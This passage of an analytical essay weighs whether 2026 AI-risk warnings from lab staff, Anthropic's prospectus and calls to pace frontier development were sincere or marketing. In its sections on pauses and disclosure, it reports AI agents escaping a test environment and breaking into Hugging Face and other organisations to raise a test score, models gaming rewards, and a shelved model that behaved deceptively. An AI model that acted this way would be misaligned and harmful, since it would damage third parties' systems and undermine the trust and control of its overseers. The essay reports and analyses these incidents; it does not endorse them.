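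Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, made the milder charge that the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not", even though he accepts that the risks may be real. Coxon's lost equity does not rebut this charge, because a sincere warning can still help a company that had no part in it.

The suspicion that Anthropic wanted the posts rests on three observations, each of which needs to be tested separately: the posts came shortly before the share sale, Anthropic did not visibly punish Hubinger, and AI companies seem to gain from this kind of talk.

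### Does the timing look planned?

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early June | Anthropic files confidentially to go public |
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| Late August | Outside researchers publish a detailed account of the attack |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns, and Hubinger and Marks respond |
| Early to mid-November | Coxon's first Anthropic shares would have vested |
| 19 November | Trading in Anthropic's shares begins |

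The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* called this "a curious time" for people to resign from Anthropic and talk up the destructive power of its technology. But a warning would have looked suspicious at any point between the confidential filing and the first day of trading, a period of more than five months.

Lichtenberg counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the labs since 2023. The others are Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever's from OpenAI in May 2024, Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026, and an open letter in July 2026. The five events span about 40 months, and two of them came in the three months after Anthropic filed, which is more than we'd expect if such events were spread evenly. But five events are too few to prove much,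 and a longer list would include the extinction statement of 2023 and the "Right to Warn" letter of 2024, both long before the filing.

Researchers had also gained new reasons to worry about AI systems during those three months. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* describes a series of disclosures that began with Hugging Face and later included attacks by Anthropic's and Meta's agents on other organisations. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the August report about Hugging Face, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Coxon cited the attacks as evidence of danger when he spoke to Axios. He had only joined Anthropic in about May, so he could hardly have resigned much earlier.

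A sincere critic might also have chosen September because of the share sale. Reporters were paying close attention to Anthropic, and people about to buy its shares had a particular reason to listen. The timing is consistent with wanting to help the sale, wanting to disrupt it, or not thinking about it.

The reach of the posts is harder to explain as planned. By X's count, Coxon's first post drew 169 million views within a week, while Sharma's resignation seven months earlier drew about one million in two days. A publicist planning such a resignation would have had little reason to expect more views than Sharma's received. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon reached a public already angry about data centres, and cites a survey in which 77% of respondents worried that data centres would raise electricity bills. He also cites research on cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often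 people hear it, whether or not it is true. A cascade may start because a few large accounts happened to share an early post.

The charge about timing fits Anthropic's own publications better than Coxon's thread, because Anthropic chooses when to publish and there is no evidence that it chose when Coxon resigned. Days after the confidential filing in June, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

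### Why Anthropic might have left Hubinger alone

IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reported that Anthropic declined to comment on the posts. A sceptic might ask why the company didn't discipline Hubinger or contradict him if it disliked the posts.

Anthropic had few good ways to do either. Dismissing Hubinger would have removed the head of its alignment science team and given reporters a second departure to write about. Contradicting him would have been awkward because Amodei had put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%. Ordering him to stop talking would have supported Coxon's claim that people at the labs soften their fears in public. It would also have angered many staff, some of whom had signed the July letter asking the US government to help develop ways to slow AI research. Executives may have privately asked Hubinger to be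 more careful without outsiders knowing.

US securities rules also restrict how companies can promote themselves before selling shares, so refusing to comment was the safest course for Anthropic whether or not its executives were pleased.

Still, a company that found the posts intolerable would have acted, so the lack of visible punishment is slight evidence that Anthropic tolerated them. Suppose 95% of companies that welcomed such posts would leave the employee alone, and 80% of companies that disliked them would do the same. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that Anthropic welcomed the posts would raise that estimate to only 54%.

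### Who gains from the warnings?

The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* observes that companies like Anthropic warn of danger and then raise tens of billions of dollars. Marcus claims that venture capitalists put in billions more every time someone screams that AI will kill us all. But the labs raise money so often, and people at the labs warn so often, that some investment will follow nearly every warning even if the warnings have no effect. Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that fear had driven investment and found none.

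The content of the September posts is more informative. Hubinger's post may have exaggerated the technology's power, which could impress investors, but it did nothing to reassure regulators. He said that Anthropic had no plan for controlling a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one, and I doubt a marketing department would have approved that statement.

Coxon's proposals would not have helped Anthropic sell shares either. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon failed to say what people should do about the danger, but his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in full in Turkish, did contain some suggestions. Coxon thought that attacks like the one on Hugging Face had made it more feasible for American labs to agree on a pace of development. He added that avoiding a global race might require costly steps such as a temporary ban on making models more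 capable. Such a ban would have delayed the more capable models that Anthropic's investors were paying for.

### What investors and analysts told Axios

Two days after the resignation, Peck published interviews with people who follow AI companies professionally. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, said "No" when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, and added that the question doesn't necessarily come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said investors were focused on how much revenue the labs could earn. He thought the attention was useful for a roadshow, the series of meetings in which a company presents itself to investors before selling shares.

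Peck also reports an argument that danger is good for sales. If AI is a serious threat, governments and companies have to buy AI to defend themselves, which makes an optional expense compulsory. This reasoning fits warnings about hacking, because a bank can use Claude to find flaws in its software before criminals do. But it fits Hubinger's warning poorly, because a bank can't protect itself from a superintelligence by subscribing to a product whose maker admits it doesn't know how to control one.

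Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried far more about an operational or security failure than about human extinction. He cited CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a large part of its market value after releasing a faulty update. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said investors were "all over the map", and that some feared the talk would lead the White House to take a stake in an AI company and dilute their own.

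One reporter chose to quote these four people, two of whom are analysts. Nobody surveyed the people who later bought the shares.

Their calm is also compatible with thinking that Hubinger is right. Suppose an investor with $100 can buy Anthropic shares that she expects to be worth $130 in a year, or a bond that will be worth $105. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1% a year. Both investments are worthless if everyone dies, so this risk reduces their expected values to about $128.60 and $103.90. The shares are still the better purchase, so she can believe in the danger and ignore it when she decides what to buy.

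Government action, by contrast, could reduce the value of Anthropic's shares without affecting the bond. At the $2 trillion valuation discussed in newspapers, publicity that raised the share price by 1% would be worth $20 billion. Raising the chance of a law that halved the company's value by two percentage points would create an expected loss of the same size. To profit from the warnings, Anthropic would need to be confident that they would attract attention without leading to legislation.

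It had little reason for such confidence. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was arranging a briefing for other senators. The following month, Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* cited Hubinger's estimate while arguing for public ownership of the industry.

### Bad marketing, but perhaps a good career move

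Alex Kantrowitz made a similar argument in Big Technology. He thinks the danger of extinction can't be quantified, but that many people in Silicon Valley sincerely fear it. If the posts were marketing, he wrote, they were "a massive failure", because politicians were using the researchers' warnings to call for hearings and pauses just when the labs needed to grow fast enough to justify their valuations.

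This is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic planned the posts, although a company can misjudge its own publicity. His fear that the episode might damage the share sale now looks excessive, since Anthropic's shares rose on their first day, but that was two months later. An executive deciding in September whether to encourage such posts would have had to consider a possible pause.

Kantrowitz also pointed out that a critic can gain from speaking even when the company loses. People who denounce AI companies can get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with groups that campaign against AI. He didn't think this invalidated their warnings, but it does give a departing employee a reason to sound alarmed, since a former researcher who puts the risk at 0.1% will get few invitations. Coxon soon appeared on Fox News, CNN and PBS. He could not have counted on that much attention before he posted,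 but he knew he was giving up his Anthropic shares.

### Sincere people can be wrong

Marcus accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, but he thinks they are wrong about the date and that AI will not kill everyone by 2030. He expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, but has never seen a sophisticated account of how it would then kill every human. He thinks people at the labs know a great deal about the technology but have no special knowledge of how wars work or how the world would respond. His objection is stronger against Coxon's deadline than against Hubinger's estimate, which covers a longer period and puts humanity's chance of surviving it at almost 90%.

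Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, also accepts that the fear may be real. He blames the industry for cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and suspects that the industry now believes its own myth. That could be true of some people at the labs, but it is less convincing about Amodei. Alexander documents that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry.

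### The researchers and the company

Newspapers often treated the posts as Anthropic's warning, but Marks said he was writing for himself, Hubinger gave a personal estimate, and Coxon no longer worked there. Anthropic stated its position in its August report. Hubinger was worried about later models, so he didn't contradict the report's low ratings. But he told the public that Anthropic had no plan for those models, which a reader of the ratings could easily have missed.

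Coxon claims that executives, who were senior to him, say less in public than in private. Marks's impression that concern rises with seniority gives this claim some support, but it is not survey data. If Marks is right, owning more shares has not stopped senior staff from worrying, perhaps because the people who joined earliest were already the most worried. Their shares may still affect how much of that worry they express.

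The episode is weaker evidence that Anthropic silences its researchers. Hubinger and Marks described the danger bluntly while they were still employees, and Marks listed commercial incentives among the reasons the work continues. Coxon, who was free to criticize his former employer more harshly, told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He expected the pressure to race to eventually force such compromises.

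## Pauses, a shelved model and the calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, six weeks before Coxon resigned, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help them escape the race he described. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the 1,134 signatories included chief executives and chief scientists.

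They asked Washington to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Zvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted a way to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down now. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the regulatory climate. The government had recently caused the suspension of Anthropic's newest models and made OpenAI split its GPT-5.6 release into restricted tiers.

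Anyone whose employer approved of the letter had little to lose by signing it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had helped to word the letter, and that Altman told reporters that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest". But the launch-day copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 267 anonymous signatures, almost a quarter of the total. Those people probably saw some risk in giving their names, even to a request that their bosses supported.

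### Amodei's essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei called for slower AI progress. He wrote that AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but he now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

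| Amodei's proposal | What it involves | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders such as METR get employee-like access, check safety practices and report incidents | Nobody else; Anthropic committed to it at once |
| Coordination among democracies | Labs adopt common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress | Rival labs, and governments where the law is an obstacle |
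| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones | Governments, including China's |

Anthropic made only the first promise unconditionally. Letting evaluators in doesn't slow anything down by itself, but it can embarrass a lab, as METR's November review of Anthropic did.

According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman agreed the same day and promised evaluators the same access to OpenAI. Amodei had warned that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and needed government support. Altman replied the next day that labs could start without waiting for new legislation or an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

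Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he then added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That drops much of what he had just endorsed, because Amodei was worried about AI that speeds up research inside a lab and agents that escape during tests, and both dangers arise before a model goes on sale.

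Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* described the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

### Why a conditional offer can be rational

Lawfare also quotes Anthropic as saying that it would expect to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so". The other labs would have to do so verifiably. A lab that was worried about the risks might have nothing better to offer, though Anthropic could also have made this promise without ever expecting to keep it.

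Suppose two labs are each deciding whether to slow down. A lab that slows alone loses $200m of sales to its rival. If both slow, neither takes the other's customers, and each loses only $50m from releasing its products later. A worried lab values the added safety at $100m for each lab that slows, and an unworried lab sees no value in it.

| Result for the lab, in $m | Worried lab | Unworried lab |
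|---|---|---|
| Both labs slow down | +150 | −50 |
| Only this lab slows down | −100 | −200 |
| Only its rival slows down | +300 | +200 |
| Neither slows down | 0 | 0 |

The worried lab does better by carrying on, whatever its rival does. It gets $300m instead of $150m if the rival slows, and avoids a $100m loss if the rival doesn't. Yet it would much prefer both labs to slow than neither. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it makes sense for such a lab to refuse to slow down alone but offer to do so with others.

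The unworried lab would lose $50m if its rival accepted the offer. But if making the offer brings it publicity worth $5m, the offer is profitable as long as the chance of acceptance is below 10%. Outsiders can therefore learn more from a conditional pledge when other labs are likely to accept it. Altman's agreement made acceptance more likely in September, and Trump's refusal made it less likely.

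Neither lab in the table would pause alone. A real lab that pauses alone must value safety more than the worried lab in the example does, lose less than $200m by pausing, or have some other reason.

### What the labs stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some work that summer without waiting for an agreement. Most of the stopped work was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards.

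| Lab | Trigger | What it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The attack on Hugging Face | RL training of its latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| OpenAI | The attack, and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability | Its largest planned RL run | 28 August |
| Anthropic | Break-ins by its models during security tests | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | By 31 August |
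| Anthropic | The same | Higher-risk RL environments | Mostly after several weeks; some were still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI | A research model gained limited internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 1 October |
| OpenAI | Failed safety and alignment tests | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI called off the release |

These pauses stopped only some training. During the first one, OpenAI continued smaller-scale training, evaluations and product work. When it restarted the largest run, it was still holding back some smaller experimental ones. Anthropic paused only particular training environments.

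The September pause covered more of OpenAI's work but was probably short. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, which carries a Reuters report, dates the triggering incident to 2 September, while Press Trust of India gave 20 September. If the later date is right, the pause lasted less than two weeks. OpenAI used it to tighten security and bar internet access during frontier training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened, so anyone who praised the company in mid-October for not training its most capable models may have done so after training had resumed.

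Before the public knew about the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had also paused internal access to a model built for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), an OpenAI post dated 20 July, explains that the company did so after seeing failures that its existing tests had missed.

### What the pauses cost

There is no public estimate of the revenue that either lab lost. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4m and $15m, but that estimate does not include the cost of the pause.

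A rough calculation suggests that short delays are affordable. OpenAI had revenue of $6.7bn in the second quarter, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). That is about $515m a week. If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, delaying it for two weeks would cost about $100m, less than 1% of OpenAI's $12.3bn operating loss in the same quarter. The cost could be far higher if customers left for a rival and stayed there, or lower if OpenAI used the idle chips for other work.

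OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. Unlike the cost of the pauses, this expense continues as long as OpenAI keeps the system running.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes some costly measures Anthropic took before the summer's incidents. In February, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

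Anthropic did this work before there was a public scandal to respond to, so the work is better evidence of what the company cared about than a pause that followed a scandal. Some of the work also made commercial sense, because customers don't want a model that cheats on its tasks, and a lab whose model is stolen loses its most valuable property.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra looks more expensive, since the company had planned to release the model within weeks. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the model failed several tests, including one for honesty. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) gave much the same explanation, citing the New York Times.

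OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so by withholding the successor it gave up only the extra sales a better version would have brought. It had also called GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model to date" that same month, and releasing a dishonest successor would have embarrassed it. Even a lab with no fear of catastrophe might have withheld a model that deceived its customers. Still, companies often release flawed software and fix it later, and OpenAI chose not to.

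### Who disclosed the Hugging Face attack

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios reported that the agents were trying to score higher on a security test. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

OpenAI went public within about a day of finding out, which is fast. But Hugging Face, the victim, had already announced the attack and had every reason to look for the culprit. If Hugging Face had identified OpenAI first, the story would have been about a cover-up as well as an attack. OpenAI chose to disclose its role, but silence would have been risky, so the disclosure is weak evidence of unusual candour.

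OpenAI's announcement did prompt Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The UK's AI Security Institute itself reported another case on 4 August, after Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Many of them might never have found out otherwise, though OpenAI's lawyers may have advised the company to tell them.

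OpenAI also told the White House in August that it planned to delay Astra. An official described this to Axios as voluntary (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). After the government's June order against Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to keep officials informed.

### Did safety delay OpenAI's share sale?

On 11 September Altman told Fortune's editor-in-chief that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that "given everything happening with safety", it would be an "ill-advised moment". If safety was really the reason, the delay would be one of the costliest acts of the year.

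The timetable had hardly changed, however. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, points out that the expected date had been 2027 for months, though the reasons given for it varied. In June, OpenAI was reportedly considering a delay after SpaceX's shares rose and then fell sharply following its share sale, and Altman was reportedly holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. In August, OpenAI's finance chief told staff that it would be a public company in 2027, or possibly sooner if business went well. So Altman gave up, at most, the chance of a sale in the last few months of 2026.

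OpenAI didn't urgently need the money from going public either. It had raised $122bn in March. By the end of September it was seeking at least $30bn more from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public* (Raj, 2026). Its second-quarter losses had grown faster than its revenue, which would have made it harder to impress public investors.

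Altman may still have been sincere about safety. The valuation OpenAI was seeking had passed the one he had reportedly been waiting for, so price alone no longer explains the delay very well. On 29 September he gave a more specific reason, that going public during such a large change in capability could pressure OpenAI to put investors' expectations ahead of safety. That is close to the deflation claim and comes from someone who deals with such investors, although private investors who pay $30bn also have expectations.

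### Caution, repair, lawsuits or rivalry

Most of the pauses followed failures that outsiders already knew about or were about to learn of. A company might pause at such a moment to repair its reputation, or because it had sincerely believed its safeguards worked and had just found out that they didn't. The incident that reportedly set off the September pause is more informative because the model gained only limited internet access and OpenAI contained it, so the company could perhaps have corrected the setting and said nothing. But the Associated Press linked that pause to a more embarrassing discovery, that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

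Fear of lawsuits would also explain much of what the labs stopped. A company whose software breaks into other people's computers can be sued for damages, and after the attack OpenAI first stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. But a lab that feared an escape for its own sake would have started with the same step. Liability does less to explain why OpenAI then demanded stronger evidence of good behaviour before its largest training run, since a secure network would have prevented most claims for damages.

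The idea that labs wanted to slow their rivals fits the calls for pacing better than it fits the pauses, which slowed only the lab that made them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. In the earlier example, suppose an agreement would also protect the leading lab's position, and that this protection is worth $80m to the lab. Even an unworried leader would then gain $30m if both labs slowed down, so outsiders would learn very little from its offer. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let labs do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

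An agreement that slows every lab equally keeps the leader ahead, but one that limits only the most capable models lets the others catch up. Musk's company was behind Anthropic, yet he endorsed the essay. The rivalry theory makes that hard to explain, although he evidently expected research to continue.

OpenAI has a similar interest in stricter rules. In the newsletter that covered its August pause, it called for changes to California's SB 53 that would require labs to monitor frontier models during training and strengthen their cybersecurity. OpenAI had just built such a monitoring system, so the monitoring requirement would raise its rivals' costs more than its own, though it would also make their models safer.

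Rivalry doesn't explain why OpenAI paused first. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI announced its August measures days after Anthropic had argued, in a 186-page risk report, that its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. OpenAI could have cited its more cautious competitor's argument as a reason to continue. Public failure probably determined when OpenAI acted, but some of its measures, including holding back its largest run for weeks, went further than satisfying reporters required.

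Anthropic took its largest step after its share sale. On 30 November, eleven days after trading began, it paused the general release of new advanced models. Investors had already paid for their shares, so the pause could no longer reduce what Anthropic raised from the sale, but the company could still lose customers. Musk had said that this kind of restraint, a pause on releases, was compatible with research continuing at full speed.

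## What Anthropic told investors in its prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus on Form S-1 with the SEC, the securities regulator. The prospectus contains the company's accounts, its plans and its risk factors, the things that could harm the investment. Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft in June 2026 and published its 335-page filing on 26 October, before investors bought its shares in November.

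A prospectus also has to attract buyers. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* describes the usual S-1 as part box-checking and part sales pitch. But unlike an essay or an interview, a prospectus exposes the company to lawsuits from anyone it misleads into buying shares.

### Why lawyers list everything

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the filing misstated an important fact or left out one that it needed to include. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The directors, the officers who signed the filing and the banks that sold the shares may also have to pay, unless they can show that they took reasonable care, a defence the company itself can't use.

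An SEC rule, Item 105 of Regulation S-K, requires companies to discuss the main factors that make their shares risky. These disclosures also protect companies, because a buyer would struggle to claim that a company hid a risk it described. In 1995 Congress gave companies some protection for forecasts that turn out wrong, but it excluded initial public offerings. A company going public therefore relies on an older doctrine that lets judges dismiss a complaint about a forecast if specific warnings accompanied it.

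Suppose a company sells $81bn of shares, which then lose half their value because of a danger its prospectus didn't mention. Buyers could claim about $40bn. A paragraph warning of the danger would be worth about $40,000 to the company if it reduced the chance of such a claim by one in a million, and it would probably cost less than that to write.

The law gives companies a much stronger reason to avoid leaving risks out than to avoid exaggerating them. Investors sue when their shares fall, and they would struggle to show that they lost money because the company had made its product sound too dangerous. So even a company that didn't fear catastrophe would have a reason to mention it.

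Finance research indicates that these lists are not all boilerplate. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell and colleagues, 2014) found that riskier companies disclosed more risk factors in their annual reports, and that investors took the information into account. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) found that share prices reacted more strongly to risk factors with specific details, such as names, dates and amounts. Both studies covered ordinary business risks, so their findings may not apply to the risk of human extinction, which investors have no experience of pricing.

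### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic listed 88 risk factors over 93 pages, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words, so a long risk section doesn't necessarily mean that a company's product could cause a catastrophe.

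SpaceX is a better comparison because it owns xAI and went public under the same law a few months earlier. Its risk factors took up about 38 of 277 pages, or 14%, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. Anthropic's took up 28%. The law can't explain that difference, but SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, whose dangers are easier to describe.

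Anthropic began its list of risks with the behaviour of its own models, which "have in the past behaved, and may in the future behave" in unintended or misaligned ways. The past tense matters legally because a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for describing the misuse of users' data as only a possibility when it had already happened. Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests, so Anthropic could not safely present such behaviour as hypothetical.

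The warning that made headlines was about advanced AI in general. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's statement that such systems, without enough safeguards and oversight, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic thought these risks were particularly likely if people misused the systems, turned them into weapons or let them act with great autonomy.

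According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, Anthropic attributed this concern both to people within the company and to "other researchers, regulators, policymakers, and industry participants". Press accounts quote no probability of extinction from the filing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, gives Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%, but as background drawn from his public statements.

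Anthropic was more specific about why it might lose control of its models:

- AI that speeds up Anthropic's research could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".
- Claude writes much of the company's code and does some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it.
- Models have become better at hiding their objectives, which may make their alignment harder to measure.
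- Models may realise that someone is testing them, which limits what the tests can show.
- Some abilities may come to light only after release, when they have already caused harm.

Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These are serious admissions for a company whose customers want reliable software. The prospectus lists them alongside remote commercial risks, such as governments treating Claude as sentient and its use raising questions of "digital slavery". We'd expect that mixture from lawyers who want to list every possible risk.

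### Compared with what staff said in September

| Subject | Statements in September | The prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Hubinger put the chance above 10% within a decade | People inside and outside Anthropic have raised concerns |
| Control of future AI | Hubinger said there was no plan yet for superintelligence | Progress could outrun the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard models |
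| Swarms of agents | Amodei feared they could take over computers across the internet within 6 to 12 months | Autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |

The prospectus covers much the same subjects but leaves out the probability and the date. Hubinger said that Anthropic has no plan now, but the prospectus presents this as something that may happen later.

Part of the reason may be legal. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over a statement of opinion if the company didn't sincerely hold it, or if leaving out facts about its basis made it misleading. If Anthropic had written that it believed there was a 25% chance of disaster, a court could have asked whether it believed this and how it arrived at the figure, whereas a statement that people have raised concerns is true as long as they have raised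 them.

Item 105 also covers only risks to the investment. A securities lawyer has little reason to dwell on human extinction, since no shareholders would be left to sue. A smaller disaster that led to lawsuits, lost customers and a government ban matters much more to the lawyer. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic wrote far more about the risks to investors than about the risks to everyone else. He wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public.

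### Candid, evasive or merely careful?

Much of the press treated the filing as extraordinarily frank. Mills called its risk factors the "wildest" in the history of share sales. But Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies such sales, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

Zvi read the prospectus closely and came to nearly the opposite conclusion from the press. He said Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. He thought the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible, and that it was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He also noted that Anthropic's central business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals otherwise. Investors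 could therefore read about this process both as a plan for growth and as a threat to the company's control of its models.

The two readings compare the filing with different things. It was extreme for a share sale, since few companies, if any, have told investors that their technology could threaten humanity, but mild compared with what Anthropic's chief executive and alignment lead had said a month earlier. Only the second comparison bears on whether Anthropic stated less risk than its people believed, and on that question Zvi has the better case. The legal explanations make the mildness less suspicious, but investors still got a calmer account than the one Hubinger gave on X.

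Zvi also thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. This fits the draft that Reuters saw in September, in which Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models was inherent to staying at the frontier. Yet eleven days after trading began, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Either it was more willing to give up sales than it had suggested in the draft, or something had changed in the meantime.

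The State of AI, a news site, had predicted in September that the prospectus would be a real test. It argued that Anthropic could discuss existential risk with unusually few consequences until it had to describe that risk in a document its officers and directors would sign. The signatures do make the filing different from an interview, but mainly by discouraging the signers from saying too little about risk, so the filing is a poor test of whether Anthropic exaggerates.

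A risk factor also doesn't commit the company to any safeguards, whereas a safety framework might. A company that warns of catastrophe in a prospectus can carry on as before, with better protection against shareholder lawsuits. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

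Outsiders can therefore infer little from the existential-risk sentence about whether Anthropic's leaders are sincerely worried. If 95% of labs with worried leaders would include such a sentence, and 90% of labs with unworried leaders and good lawyers would too, someone who initially put the chance that Anthropic's leaders are worried at 50% would raise it to just over 51%.

The founders' letter to prospective shareholders is a better place to look for danger used as advertising, because no rule required it to mention catastrophe. The founders wrote that building AI means harnessing "cognition itself", and that anything so powerful can do harm as well as good. They then presented Anthropic as a company founded in large part to avoid the dangers. This is close to what the critics describe, because the danger makes the product sound powerful and the company sound necessary. But the letter is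 also consistent with what several of the founders were saying before Anthropic existed.

### The political cost of warning

Anthropic told investors that its warnings might hurt its business. It said its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It listed investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas as possible consequences. It also said that it had backed political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expected to continue.

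Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that its public positions and its executives' statements "have attracted" criticism from influential political figures. This is evidence against the idea that talking about frightening risks only helps a lab. It should be discounted somewhat, because lawyers who list every possible risk will include political ones, but the criticism had certainly happened. In September, the month of Amodei's essay on slowing down, Trump mocked him online as a "perfect little angel".

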